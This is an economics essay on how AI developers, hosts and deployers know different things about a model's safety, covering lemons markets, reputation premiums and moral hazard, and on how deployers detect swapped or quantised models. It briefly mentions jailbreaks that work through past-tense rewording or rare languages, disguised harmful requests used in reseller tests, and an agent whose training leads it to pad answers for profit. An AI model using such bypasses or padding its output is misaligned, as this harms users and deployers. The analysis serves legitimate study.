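# Information asymmetry between AI developers and deployers about model safety

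## Developers, deployers and what each can know about a licensed model

Most organisations that use a large AI model license it from the company that built it, put it into a product or their own work, and answer to their customers for the results. The company that built the model usually knows things about its safety that the licensee does not, such as what went into the training, which tests went badly and what changes are coming. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and since the 1970s they have studied how it distorts the markets for used cars, repairs and labour. Two of its effects matter for AI licences. The first is adverse selection, in which buyers who cannot tell a careful seller from a careless one pay both an average price, which may drive the careful seller out of the market. The second is moral hazard, in which a seller whose conduct nobody can observe has less reason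 to take care once a contract is in force.

A licence can involve four parties. The developer trains the model and licenses it to others. The deployer uses the model under licence, such as a hospital that drafts discharge letters with it or a bank that offers its customers a chat assistant. The host runs the model on its computers for the deployer, and may also be the developer. The end user reads the letter or talks to the assistant, and often bears the harm when something goes wrong. Resellers can lengthen the chain. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on language models in emergency settings, says that the details of a model's development become harder to trace once a third party packages it into software, and that the people who sell the package may not understand how it works. A deployer that buys from a reseller may therefore be questioning someone who knows little more about the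 model than it does.

### Forms of licence

How much a deployer can find out depends a good deal on where the model runs. Under access through an application programming interface (API), the developer hosts the model on its own computers, and the deployer's software sends requests to it. The deployer sees its own inputs, the outputs and the bill, and some developers also show the intermediate text the model produces before answering. The deployer can change the standing instructions sent with each request, the documents it attaches and any filters on its own side. It can test the model on whatever inputs it is willing to pay for, but it learns only how the model behaves, and only for the version running that day. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual count of what AI companies make public, scored 13 companies. Eight of them, including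 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offered their flagship model through an API.

The other five, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released their models' weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does. Anyone with the hardware can run such an open-weight model, and a deployer without it can pay a host. A deployer that pays a host lacks information held by both the developer and the host. The developer knows how it made the model, and the host knows what numerical precision it runs the model at, which filters it applies, and whether it has quietly substituted a cheaper version for the one it advertised. The deployer can switch hosts and change whatever settings the host exposes. It can also test the host's service from outside and, because the weights are public, can in principle run a reference copy elsewhere and compare the answers.

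A deployer that runs the weights itself sees every input and output and decides when, if ever, the version changes. It can retrain the model on its own data, add or remove safeguards, and test the model's inner workings as well as its behaviour. But testing the inner workings is of limited use because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, even with full access to the model.

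*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and points out that most "open" models come without their training code and data. It also describes a problem of hidden heritage, in which developers often train one model on the outputs or judgements of another and rarely document it in any standard way. A deployer therefore cannot tell whether a model's refusal behaviour comes from its developer or from another company's upstream model. The deployer does know how the model is actually used, whereas the developer can seldom monitor what happens to weights it has released.

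### What the developer keeps to itself

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this stays undisclosed. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. The figures from Wan and colleagues give an idea of how much is withheld, but they count only public disclosure, and a large customer may get more under a confidentiality agreement.

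Of the 13 companies, only IBM named the sources of the training data it had licensed. This matters for safety because developers can filter out dangerous material, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, and a deployer cannot tell what the developer removed without knowing what the data originally contained.

Twelve of the 13 developers published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. A missing result may mean that the developer ran no test, or that it ran one and disliked the result.

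Developers already know about some failures. Researchers have bypassed safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense or translating it into a language that was rare in the training data. A developer whose own testers find such a weakness does not have to disclose it, though a deployer with customers who write in that language would badly want to know. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards, the fact sheets published alongside models, often give a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the failures observed or the conditions that triggered them.

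Eight of the companies in the index listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three of them, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published evaluations of how well these worked. Deployers could learn from the other five that a safeguard existed, but not how effective it was. Nine companies published some kind of roadmap for planned updates, but six, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without one, a deployer may struggle to confirm that it is still using the version it tested.

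This information gap can arise and do damage without bad faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that a developer's information on risks and safeguards directly informs how others in the supply chain should adapt their safety practices. A hospital that knows a filter misses drug-dosage errors can have a pharmacist check dosages. Otherwise, it will spread its checks evenly or put them in the wrong place.

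### Hidden type and hidden action

Economists classify private information by when it arises. By the time the parties meet, the developer has trained and tested the model. The hidden type is whatever quality is fixed by then and known to the developer but not the deployer. It would include a filter that is already weak at signing. The parties then agree on the price, the version, notice of changes, and who pays if the model does harm. After signing, the developer continues to make choices, and those the deployer cannot observe are hidden actions. For example, the developer might loosen a filter to save on computing, release an update after little testing, or cut the staff who read incident reports.

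The balance between hidden type (properties of the model that the deployer can't observe) and hidden action (conduct that it can't observe) depends on the form of licence. Under API access, the deployer faces both from a single company. With an outside host, most of the hidden type lies with the developer and most of the hidden action with the host. A deployer that runs its own copy still faces the hidden type in full but almost no hidden action, because the developer can't alter weights already on the deployer's machines, though it can still keep quiet about flaws it discovers later.

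Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, set the problem out formally for AI agents that clients hire for jobs, and the algebra carries over with the developer in the place of the hired party. Let θ be the developer's type and *a* its action after signing. The deployer gets a value *Z*(θ, *a*), which rises with both and also contains an element of chance. The action costs the developer *c*(θ, *a*). Because the deployer observes neither θ nor *a*, the contract cannot mention them, and the payment *p* can depend only on the result:

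developer's payoff = *p*(*Z*(θ, *a*)) − *c*(θ, *a*)

deployer's payoff = *Z*(θ, *a*) − *p*(*Z*(θ, *a*))

Each side signs only if it expects to gain. Extra care always raises the developer's cost *c*, but the developer recovers that cost only to the extent that the care shows up in *Z* and the contract rewards it. Under a flat licence fee, *p* is the same whatever happens, so the contract doesn't reward care at all. The developer would then have only its conscience, its reputation or the law to hold it to its standards.

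Screening and signalling are the two standard ways to narrow the gap before signing. In screening, the uninformed party tries to find out the hidden type, as when a deployer runs its own trial questions on a candidate model and judges the answers. In signalling, the informed party takes a step to prove its type, which is credible only if the step would cost a worse type more. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a used-car seller who offers a warranty, which costs the seller little if the car is sound and a lot if it isn't.

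### Why daily use does not settle the matter

The algebra assumes that the deployer can at least observe the result, which is doubtful for safety. A classification of goods helps to show why. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge after use. A deployer can judge a language model's price and response speed before paying for it, and whether its drafts read well after using it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives repairs and taxi rides as examples. After a repair, a car's owner can tell that it runs but may not know whether it needed the new part.

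In the standard account, as in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, the expert seller also diagnoses what the customer needs, and can cheat on both the diagnosis and the work. A developer who licenses a general-purpose model seldom diagnoses anything, but the buyer still cannot tell afterwards what quality it received. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea to language models sold as a service, where the buyer has trouble verifying even the quantity, because the provider bills by the token (a fragment of a word) and counts the tokens itself.

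Deployers learn little about a model's safety from using it when the failures that matter are rare and serious. Take a hypothetical case in which one model causes a serious failure once in 100,000 requests and a better one once in a million. A deployer that sends 40,000 requests a year, about 160 every working day, has a 67 per cent chance of a year without such a failure on the worse model and a 96 per cent chance on the better one. If it began by thinking the two equally likely, a year without a serious failure should raise its confidence that it has the better model from 50 per cent to only about 59 per cent.

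A deployer may also not notice every failure. A wrong dosage in a discharge letter may come to light weeks later at another clinic, or never. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when harm does surface, it is hard to trace to a design choice, partly because developers do not publish full information on how they manage risk. The cause may instead be the deployer's own instructions or the end user's question. A single bad outcome is also weak evidence that the model is bad, since a good model sometimes fails too.

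Other qualities of the same model are experience goods. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a user study that simulates a market of good and bad AI systems, buyers observe quality after use. That is a fair assumption for accuracy on everyday tasks, where mistakes are frequent enough to count. What a deployer can learn also depends on its scale. A company that sends two million requests a day would encounter the worse model's failure about 20 times a day, and could learn the rate within a week if it checked its outputs well. The hospital, with far fewer requests, has to take the same property on trust.

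### Two principal–agent problems

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, that knows more and may have different goals. The literature on AI uses the term for two different relationships. In licensing, the deployer is the principal and the developer is the agent. The developer is a company with costs, competitors and a reputation, and a contract can reward or punish it.

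The other relationship leaves out the developer and treats the model itself as the agent. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies this to organisations that adopt a language model. The organisation is the principal, and the model has the hidden characteristics because nobody can determine its tendencies from its weights. The paper goes through the phases of adoption and matches each problem to a remedy. When the organisation is choosing a model, benchmarks and model cards count as signalling, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers count as screening. The paper compares the rewards given during training for answers that human raters prefer to the bonus in a manager's contract. After deployment, a second model can monitor the outputs.

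This catalogue of techniques is useful, but it hides the conflict of interest that a licence creates. The developer's staff write the model card, and the developer profits if the card reassures deployers. Further training on human preferences may change a model without changing its developer's incentives, whereas a penalty clause changes those incentives but improves the model only if the developer responds by working on it. When a deployer retrains an open-weight model and the model picks up a bias, Kaltenpoth and Müller would class that as a hidden action by the model. Between the two companies, however, the hidden action is the deployer's, and it is the developer who doesn't know about it. Rauba and colleagues move even further from licensing, to systems in which one AI model supervises others and both principal and agent can be software.

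A model can misbehave without its developer having concealed anything, because even an honest developer may not foresee the misbehavior. A developer can also hide bad test results for a model that never harms a particular deployer. Misbehavior and concealment combine when the developer's interests influence the training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that charges by the token and is trained to increase its company's profit, which gives it an incentive to produce needlessly long answers. The client can see that the answers are long but cannot see the training choice that caused this.

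## The view that hidden safety drives careful developers out of the market

A developer that spends heavily on safety has to recover the expense through its licence fees, which is hard if deployers won't pay extra for a quality they can't see. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars, introduced the idea that this problem can push good sellers out of a market altogether.

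### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof wanted to explain why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. Someone who buys a new car doesn't know whether it is a good one or a bad one (a "lemon"). After driving it for a while, the owner has a fair idea, but second-hand buyers don't. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on offer and is less than a good one is worth. Owners of good cars tend to keep them, so the average gets worse and the price drops again.

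With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. Likewise, at every price *p*, the average car on offer has quality *p*/2, which buyers value at only three-quarters of the price, so nobody trades.

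Akerlof called the car market a "finger exercise" and took his first real case from medical insurance, where the buyer has the private knowledge. As premiums rise, healthier people drop out and leave the insurer with sicker customers. He cited a 1956 American survey in which 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover, compared with 31 per cent of those over 65. The figures fit his account, but they also fit simpler ones, such as people losing their employer's cover when they retire.

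*Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), a post on an economics blog, applies the argument to AI and concludes that developers of safe models will start to leave the market if users can't tell from using a model whether it is safe. In the post, users treat every model as a bad one, which is more pessimistic than the argument requires. A buyer who knows that some models are good should pay something for the chance of getting one, and whether the good sellers survive then depends on how common they are.

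### A licence at an average price

Suppose a company wants to license a model to answer its customers' questions in 100,000 conversations a year. The service would be worth $500,000 a year if nothing went wrong, and each serious failure would cost the company $2,000. Some developers are careful and some are careless, and the yearly figures for each type are shown below.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
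|---|---|---|
| Rate of serious failure | 1 in 10,000 conversations | 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Expected failures | 10 | 100 |
| Deployer's loss from failures | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Value of the model to the deployer | $480,000 | $300,000 |
| Developer's cost of supply | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Value minus cost | $80,000 | $50,000 |

If the deployer could tell the two developers apart, it would choose the careful one. At a fee of $420,000, for example, the deployer would gain $60,000 and the careful developer $20,000. The careless developer couldn't match that offer, because even if it charged just enough to cover its costs, the deployer would gain only $50,000.

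Now suppose that the deployer can't tell them apart and knows only that a share *q* of developers are careful. The most it will pay, in thousands of dollars, is the average value:

480*q* + 300(1 − *q*) = 300 + 180*q*

A careful developer needs at least $400,000 to cover its costs, so it stays in the market only if 300 + 180*q* is at least 400, which requires *q* to be at least 5/9, or about 56 per cent. If 80 per cent of developers are careful, the deployer will pay up to $444,000 and careful developers can stay. If only half are careful, it will pay no more than $390,000 and the careful ones leave. The deployer then works out that only careless developers remain and will pay no more than $300,000. Careless developers can still make money at that price, so they stay in the market, whereas in Akerlof's example the whole market disappeared.

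Below the threshold, each licence that would have gone to a careful developer goes to a careless one, resulting in $30,000 a year in lost gains and 90 extra serious failures. The deployer isn't cheated, because it pays no more than $300,000 for a model worth $300,000. Akerlof likewise argued that the cost of dishonest trade includes the honest business it drives away as well as the sums buyers lose. The $30,000 excludes any harm to end users that costs the deployer nothing.

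Careful developers are also vulnerable above the threshold. When 80 per cent are careful and the fee is $444,000, a careful developer makes $44,000 on the licence and a careless one makes $194,000. If one careless firm out of ten developers reforms, *q* rises by 0.1 and the fee that every developer can charge rises by $18,000, but the reformed firm spends an extra $150,000. Akerlof also observed that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for quality goes mostly to other sellers.

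The spread of quality matters as well as its average. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) develops this point mathematically. If every developer supplied the same middling model, with 55 serious failures a year and a supply cost of $325,000, the deployer would value it at $390,000. The deployer would pay the same amount in a market split evenly between careful and careless developers, but all the careful developers would leave that market, while no developer would leave the uniform one.

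The cost of care matters even more. If a careful developer could supply the deployer for $300,000, it would stay in the market however many careless rivals it had. At $310,000, it would stay as long as at least one developer in 18 was careful. Much of the work that makes a model safer, such as filtering the training data and testing before release, happens once per model, so a developer with thousands of customers can spread the expense across them. A small careful developer can't, so it is more likely to leave than a large one.

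The argument also rests on four assumptions. The first, which is open to dispute, is that developers know whether they are careful or careless and deployers don't. The second is that all developers charge the same price, because a careless developer copies whatever a careful one charges. The third is that deployers have no way to test a model before they sign, and the fourth is that developers have no reputation to lose. Each remedy for the problem aims to make at least one of these assumptions false.

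### A simulated market of AI systems

Akerlof assumes that buyers will pay less when bad sellers become common. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested whether people behave this way when they choose among AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 yes-or-no decisions: ten on whether a picture showed skin cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence. In every round, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and afterwards they learned whether the answer was right. The ten systems changed after each round, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

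Good systems gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to get about 55 per cent right, based on earlier studies. The experiment varied the number of lemons among the ten systems (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Half of the main groups saw only the systems' names. The other half also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. That made six groups of 50 people. A seventh group of 30 faced nine lemons and saw both the accuracy score and a rating of the data behind each system, which together showed which systems were lemons.

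Participants without labels responded to the number of lemons, but far too weakly. They used the systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they barely improved over 30 rounds. They likewise overestimated the number of lemons in the market with three and underestimated it in the markets with six and nine.

The accuracy label didn't change how often people used the systems, but it helped them choose among them. With three lemons in the market, people who saw the label got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than people who didn't, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. In the six-lemon market, a person who picked at random could expect to earn 3 fewer coins a round than by working alone, and one who used the label properly 3 more. People who saw the label did about as well with six lemons as with three. With nine, when three of every four highly rated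 systems were lemons, the label made no clear difference to earnings.

The group with full information could pick out the one good system every time. They answered about three more questions in ten correctly than people who faced nine lemons without labels. But they handed over only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems they knew were right 90 per cent of the time, which cost them an average of 147 coins each, or nearly five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.

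These results could either weaken or strengthen the lemons argument. Buyers who underestimate the number of lemons overpay, which would keep careful sellers in business for longer than Akerlof's model predicts, but overestimating it could drive careful sellers out of a healthy market. In the running example, suppose 70 per cent of developers are careful but deployers believe only half are. Deployers will pay $390,000 when they should be willing to pay $426,000, and the careful majority will leave.

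The experiment can't show whether that would happen with AI licences. Its prices and sellers were fixed, so no seller could leave. Its buyers were individuals playing for small sums, and a bank's procurement team may estimate risk better than they did. The hidden quality was accuracy, which participants could check after every decision. Lemons that are wrong 85 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions are much easier to catch than a model that is wrong once in 1,000 conversations. Erlei and colleagues note that if hidden safety had defined the lemons, people might have underestimated the risk even with full information.

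### Reputation and repeat purchase

Most markets have repeat buyers, who can punish a disappointing seller by buying less in future. Akerlof therefore listed brand names among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of lost sales is enough to keep firms honest. They imagined a market without courts, where customers tell one another about every bad purchase and a firm caught cheating loses all its future sales. Even then, a firm that sells at cost will cheat, because it has no future profits to lose. Firms stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that their future profits are worth more than the one-off saving from cheating.

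Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gave the price a formula. Let *c*(*q*) be the cost of supplying quality *q* (here a level of quality, not the share of careful developers), *c*(*q*₀) the cost of the lowest quality on sale, and *r* the interest rate over the time that buyers take to find out what they bought. Then

price = *c*(*q*) + *r*[*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀)]

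In the running example, a developer that secretly switches from careful to careless saves $150,000 a year. If deployers find out after a year and the interest rate is 10 per cent, a careful developer must be able to charge $400,000 + 0.1 × $150,000, or $415,000. The extra $15,000 a year, for ever, is worth $150,000 today, which is what the developer would save by cheating once. In Shapiro's model, competition pushes the price of the lowest quality down to its cost, so a deployer could get an openly careless model for $250,000 and come out $50,000 ahead. It will therefore pay up to $430,000 for a careful one, which is more than the $415,000 the developer must charge.

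The premium also repays the cost of building the reputation. In Shapiro's model, a new developer has no record, so it sells its first licence at the price of the lowest quality. A careful entrant would lose $150,000 in its first year and earn it back slowly. This favours companies with enough money to cover the early loss, and Akerlof warned that institutions which solve the lemons problem can lead to concentrations of power.

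All this depends on buyers finding out how safe a model is. In the running example, a careless model produces about eight serious failures a month and a careful one fewer than one. A deployer that recognised every failure would know within weeks which model it had, and the developer's reputation would come to reflect this. But deployers miss some failures, and others are too rare to count. If each failure were 1,000 times rarer and 1,000 times more costly, each model would be worth exactly what it was before, but the careless one would fail only about once in ten years.

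Shapiro gave safety features as an example of qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers fail to notice the true quality with probability γ, the interest rate *r* in the formula becomes *r*/(1 − γ). The next table applies this to the running example, again at 10 per cent interest, assuming that a deployer that notices no failures all year suspects nothing.

| Failures a year that the deployer traces to a careless model | Chance of a year with none (γ) | Fee needed to keep a developer careful |
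|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | $415,000 |
| 1 | 37% | $424,000 |
| 0.5 | 61% | $438,000 |
| 0.1 | 90% | $558,000 |

Reputation can keep a developer careful even when the deployer traces few failures to a careless model. The required fee stays under the deployer's ceiling of $430,000 as long as the deployer can expect to trace about 0.7 failures a year to such a model, which is fewer than one in 100 of the failures in the original example. If failures were 1,000 times rarer, however, even a deployer that noticed every one would have to pay $558,000 to keep the developer careful, which is more than the service would be worth if it never failed.

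Shapiro's formula leaves out false alarms, though, and careful developers have failures too. In the second row, if the deployer drops any developer after one failure that it traces to the model, a careful developer would lose the contract through bad luck in about one year in ten. Its future profits would be worth less, so the threat of losing them would deter carelessness less. The premium it needs would rise from about $24,000 to about $55,000, which would take the fee over the ceiling.

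Deployers could compensate for the rarity of failures by pooling their records. A hundred companies that did so would see as many failures in one year as one company sees in a hundred. Klein and Leffler assume this sort of sharing, and note that a higher premium is necessary when information spreads less well. But deployers have reasons to keep quiet about failures that embarrassed them in front of customers. Records also go out of date. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked three model releases on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and found that users took up improved models quickly and that demand settled within a few weeks. Buyers willing to switch that fast can punish a bad developer, but they have hardly any record by which to judge the new models.

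According to Shapiro, minimum standards would make reputation more effective because they limit what a developer can save by cheating. If the law forced careless developers to spend at least $325,000, cheating would save $75,000 and every premium in the table would halve.

### Prices and market shares

If a reputation for safety worked, safer models should sell for higher prices or attract more customers. A short search found no study that tests this. Research on the market for models mostly measures price, capability and use.

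Some evidence shows that buyers pay for things other than capability. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source language models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet account for less than 30 per cent of use (quoted in whoisnnamdi's newsletter post *Tokens Aren't Fungible*). Klein and Leffler would expect such a premium if customers trusted the closed developers more, but it could equally reflect speed, customer support or the trouble of switching.

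Estimates of how buyers respond to price differ. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above one, meaning a 10 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 per cent. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. The second estimate compares different models, and more expensive models are often better, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Neither estimate measures buyers' willingness to pay for fewer serious failures.

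*Lumen-bench* (2026) comes closest to comparing price and safety directly. It tests how often models take harmful actions when they can operate software tools. Across 30 models, more expensive ones took harmful actions somewhat less often, with a rank correlation of −0.378 (−1 would mean that safety always rose with price). Safety varied widely among models in the same price range, so a deployer that judged safety by price would often be wrong. The correlation also doesn't show that anyone paid for the safety, because the companies that charge most may have more money to spend on both capability and safety.

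Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained customers during a safety scandal in January 2026, when it flooded the social network X with near-nude images of real people, made at users' request. CNA's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Apptopia showing that Grok's share of the US market rose from 14 per cent in December to 17.8 per cent in January. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, reported that daily downloads rose from about 500,000 to nearly a million as the news broke. An analyst quoted by CNA thought promotion on X was the main cause. The new users were consumers rather than companies that answer to their own customers, and some may have come for the images. Most of the people harmed were not the ones choosing the product, so even buyers who knew how unsafe Grok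 was had little reason of their own to leave.

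## The view that the main danger is hidden conduct after signing

A deployer may solve the lemons problem by finding a careful developer, trying out the model and agreeing a price that covers the cost of the care. But it still depends on what the developer does next. A developer that is able to run a careful service may stop doing so once it has the contract, and nothing the deployer learned before signing will reveal this.

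### Fixed pay and unseen effort

*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) extends a model by James Mirrlees in which a principal hires an agent, who then chooses how much effort to make. The result depends on effort and luck. Both sides see the result, but only the agent sees the effort. They know the same things when they sign, so the agent, unlike the seller of a lemon, has no defect to hide at that point.

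An agent on fixed pay, such as a flat licence fee, bears the cost of effort but earns nothing extra for it, so it does as little as it can. For a company that supplies a model, "effort" covers anything that makes the service safer and costs money.

In the running example, suppose the deployer agrees to pay $420,000 a year for the careful model. A supplier that secretly serves the careless one saves $150,000 and keeps $170,000 instead of $20,000. The deployer expected to gain $60,000 but loses $120,000, because it paid $420,000 for a service worth $300,000. It also has 90 additional serious failures to deal with. Together, the two companies are $30,000 worse off, the same loss as when a careless developer displaces a careful one in the lemons market. In that case, though, the deployer paid a price that matched what it got.

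A principal that wants more than minimal effort has to let pay vary with the result. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, derives the best contract for an agent that dislikes risk and chooses between low and high effort:

1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ[1 − *f*ₗ(*x*)/*f*ₕ(*x*)]

Here *s*(*x*) is the pay for result *x*, *u*′ is the value to the agent of an extra dollar, *f*ₗ and *f*ₕ are the probabilities of *x* under low and high effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. An extra dollar is worth less to an agent that already earns more, so the left side rises with pay. The agent should therefore earn more for results that are more likely under high effort, and less for results that are more likely under low effort. Holmström found this surprising because the principal in the model designed the contract and already knows that the agent will respond with high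 effort, so it has nothing to infer from the result. But the agent would have no reason to choose high effort if pay didn't vary with the result.

How well pay based on the number of failures works depends on how well that number distinguishes a careful model from a careless one. If the deployer in the running example notices every failure, and failures occur independently, a year with 39 or fewer is likelier under the careful model and a year with 40 or more is likelier under the careless one. A careful model would almost never reach 40. But if failures were 1,000 times rarer under both models, a year without any would be only 1.09 times as likely under the careful model as under the careless one, and pay would depend almost entirely on chance.

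Holmström's main result in 1979 was that any further signal, however noisy, can improve the contract for both sides if it carries information about the agent's effort that the outcome doesn't. A test of which model is answering would be such a signal. He also noted that the problem disappears if the agent doesn't mind risk, because it can then bear the full consequences of its conduct. Contracts that make developers pay for failures draw partly on this idea.

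### What a supplier can change unseen

The crudest way to save the $150,000 is to swap in a different model without saying so. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three resellers by fingerprinting, which means sending probing questions and comparing the answers with those of known models.

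Of the 24 services, 11 failed to match the model they claimed to offer. At two of the resellers, requests for GPT-5 produced answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of the two charged OpenAI's full price. The third reseller charged 9 per cent more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, while its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match is probabilistic and doesn't prove which model was running or what the operator intended. Still, it is hard to think of an engineering accident that would lead a reseller to charge full price for what looks like a far cheaper product, and an outsider could hardly get much closer to documenting deliberate cheating.

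These resellers are unusual suppliers, though. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the paper was finished. Klein and Leffler would expect sellers like these to cheat, since they have little future trade to lose. The 46 per cent failure rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a developer's own API or an established cloud company.

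The resellers' services also differed from the official ones in safety, scoring better in some tests and worse in others. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests, disguised to get past safeguards, and scored how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at one reseller and 0.02 on the official service. With another, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.67 at the resellers and 0.90 on the official service. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better safeguards, because a weaker service can score well simply by giving answers that are less useful to a criminal. In both cases, a deployer that had tested the official model would have been wrong about the one it was using.

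A supplier can also serve the right model in compressed form. Storing each weight with fewer bits, known as quantisation, cuts the memory and computing power that a model needs and usually changes its answers only slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give these savings as one motive for substitution. They add that a busy host might reroute requests to another version of the model that has spare capacity, though they cite no case of this. A host that did so might mean no harm, but they warn that even subtle changes to a model can accidentally affect its safety.

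Hosts can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. They choose how much randomness to allow in the answers (the temperature), whether to penalise repeated words, and what standing instructions to add to each request (the system prompt). Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that hosts usually don't document these choices. For example, they found that the developer of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B applies an unannounced penalty to repeated words in its own service. Nothing suggests that this engineering choice was meant to cheat anyone, but a deployer that compared the service with its own copy of the model would find that the two behave differently. Another host adds its own system prompt and says so in its documentation. Otherwise, its customers wouldn't have known about instructions that might loosen a safeguard as easily as tighten one.

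Another case falls between engineering and cheating. All three resellers appeared to supply the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it answered only about 37 per cent of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84 per cent on the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning before it answers to save money, but could not confirm this. A hospital that checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

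Skimping on later updates is the closest of these to what Holmström meant by effort, and the hardest to prove. A developer might do half as much safety testing on the second version of a model as on the first. Deployers would know the model had changed but would have no carefully tested version of the update to compare it with. Outsiders would also struggle to tell deliberate neglect from an honest misjudgement about how much testing was enough.

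### How well deployers can detect a swap

Cai and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test. Let *P*spec(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives the answer *y* to a request *x*, and *P*actual(*y*|*x*) the probability that the service gives it. The hypothesis to be tested is that the host is honest:

*H*₀: *P*actual(*y*|*x*) = *P*spec(*y*|*x*) for every request *x* that the user might send

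The alternative hypothesis is that the two differ for at least some requests. A good test rarely flags an honest host, rarely misses a dishonest one, and needs no more requests than a deployer can afford.

Cai and colleagues first tried text classifiers, programs that learn to tell two models apart by their writing. In other researchers' earlier work, classifiers had identified different models with about 98 per cent accuracy, and had told larger from smaller models of the same family with about 80 per cent. Cai and colleagues trained theirs on four open-weight models and compressed versions of each, with 10,000 samples from every version. Accuracy was between 49 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. Standard benchmarks barely helped either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and its compressed version scored 77.8.

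This suggests that compression does little harm to performance on ordinary writing and exam questions, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations could become ten times more common without affecting either measure.

In a distribution test, the deployer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, measures how much the two sets of answers differ, and then shuffles answers between the sets to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. For smaller models, this test detected compression less than 20 per cent of the time, even when every answer came from the compressed version. It did better for larger models, but was less likely to detect compression when only some of the answers came from the compressed version. When a fifth of them did, the detection rate was about 5 per cent, the same as the test's false-positive rate for an honest host.

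The probabilities that a model assigned to each token it produced are more revealing. The same model should give almost the same probabilities wherever it runs, and Cai and colleagues found them sensitive enough to expose compression or a minor version change. But they also vary a little with the hardware and software, and the deployer needs its own copy of the model for comparison. Of 11 providers that the researchers surveyed in March 2025, seven reported at least one probability per token and four reported none.

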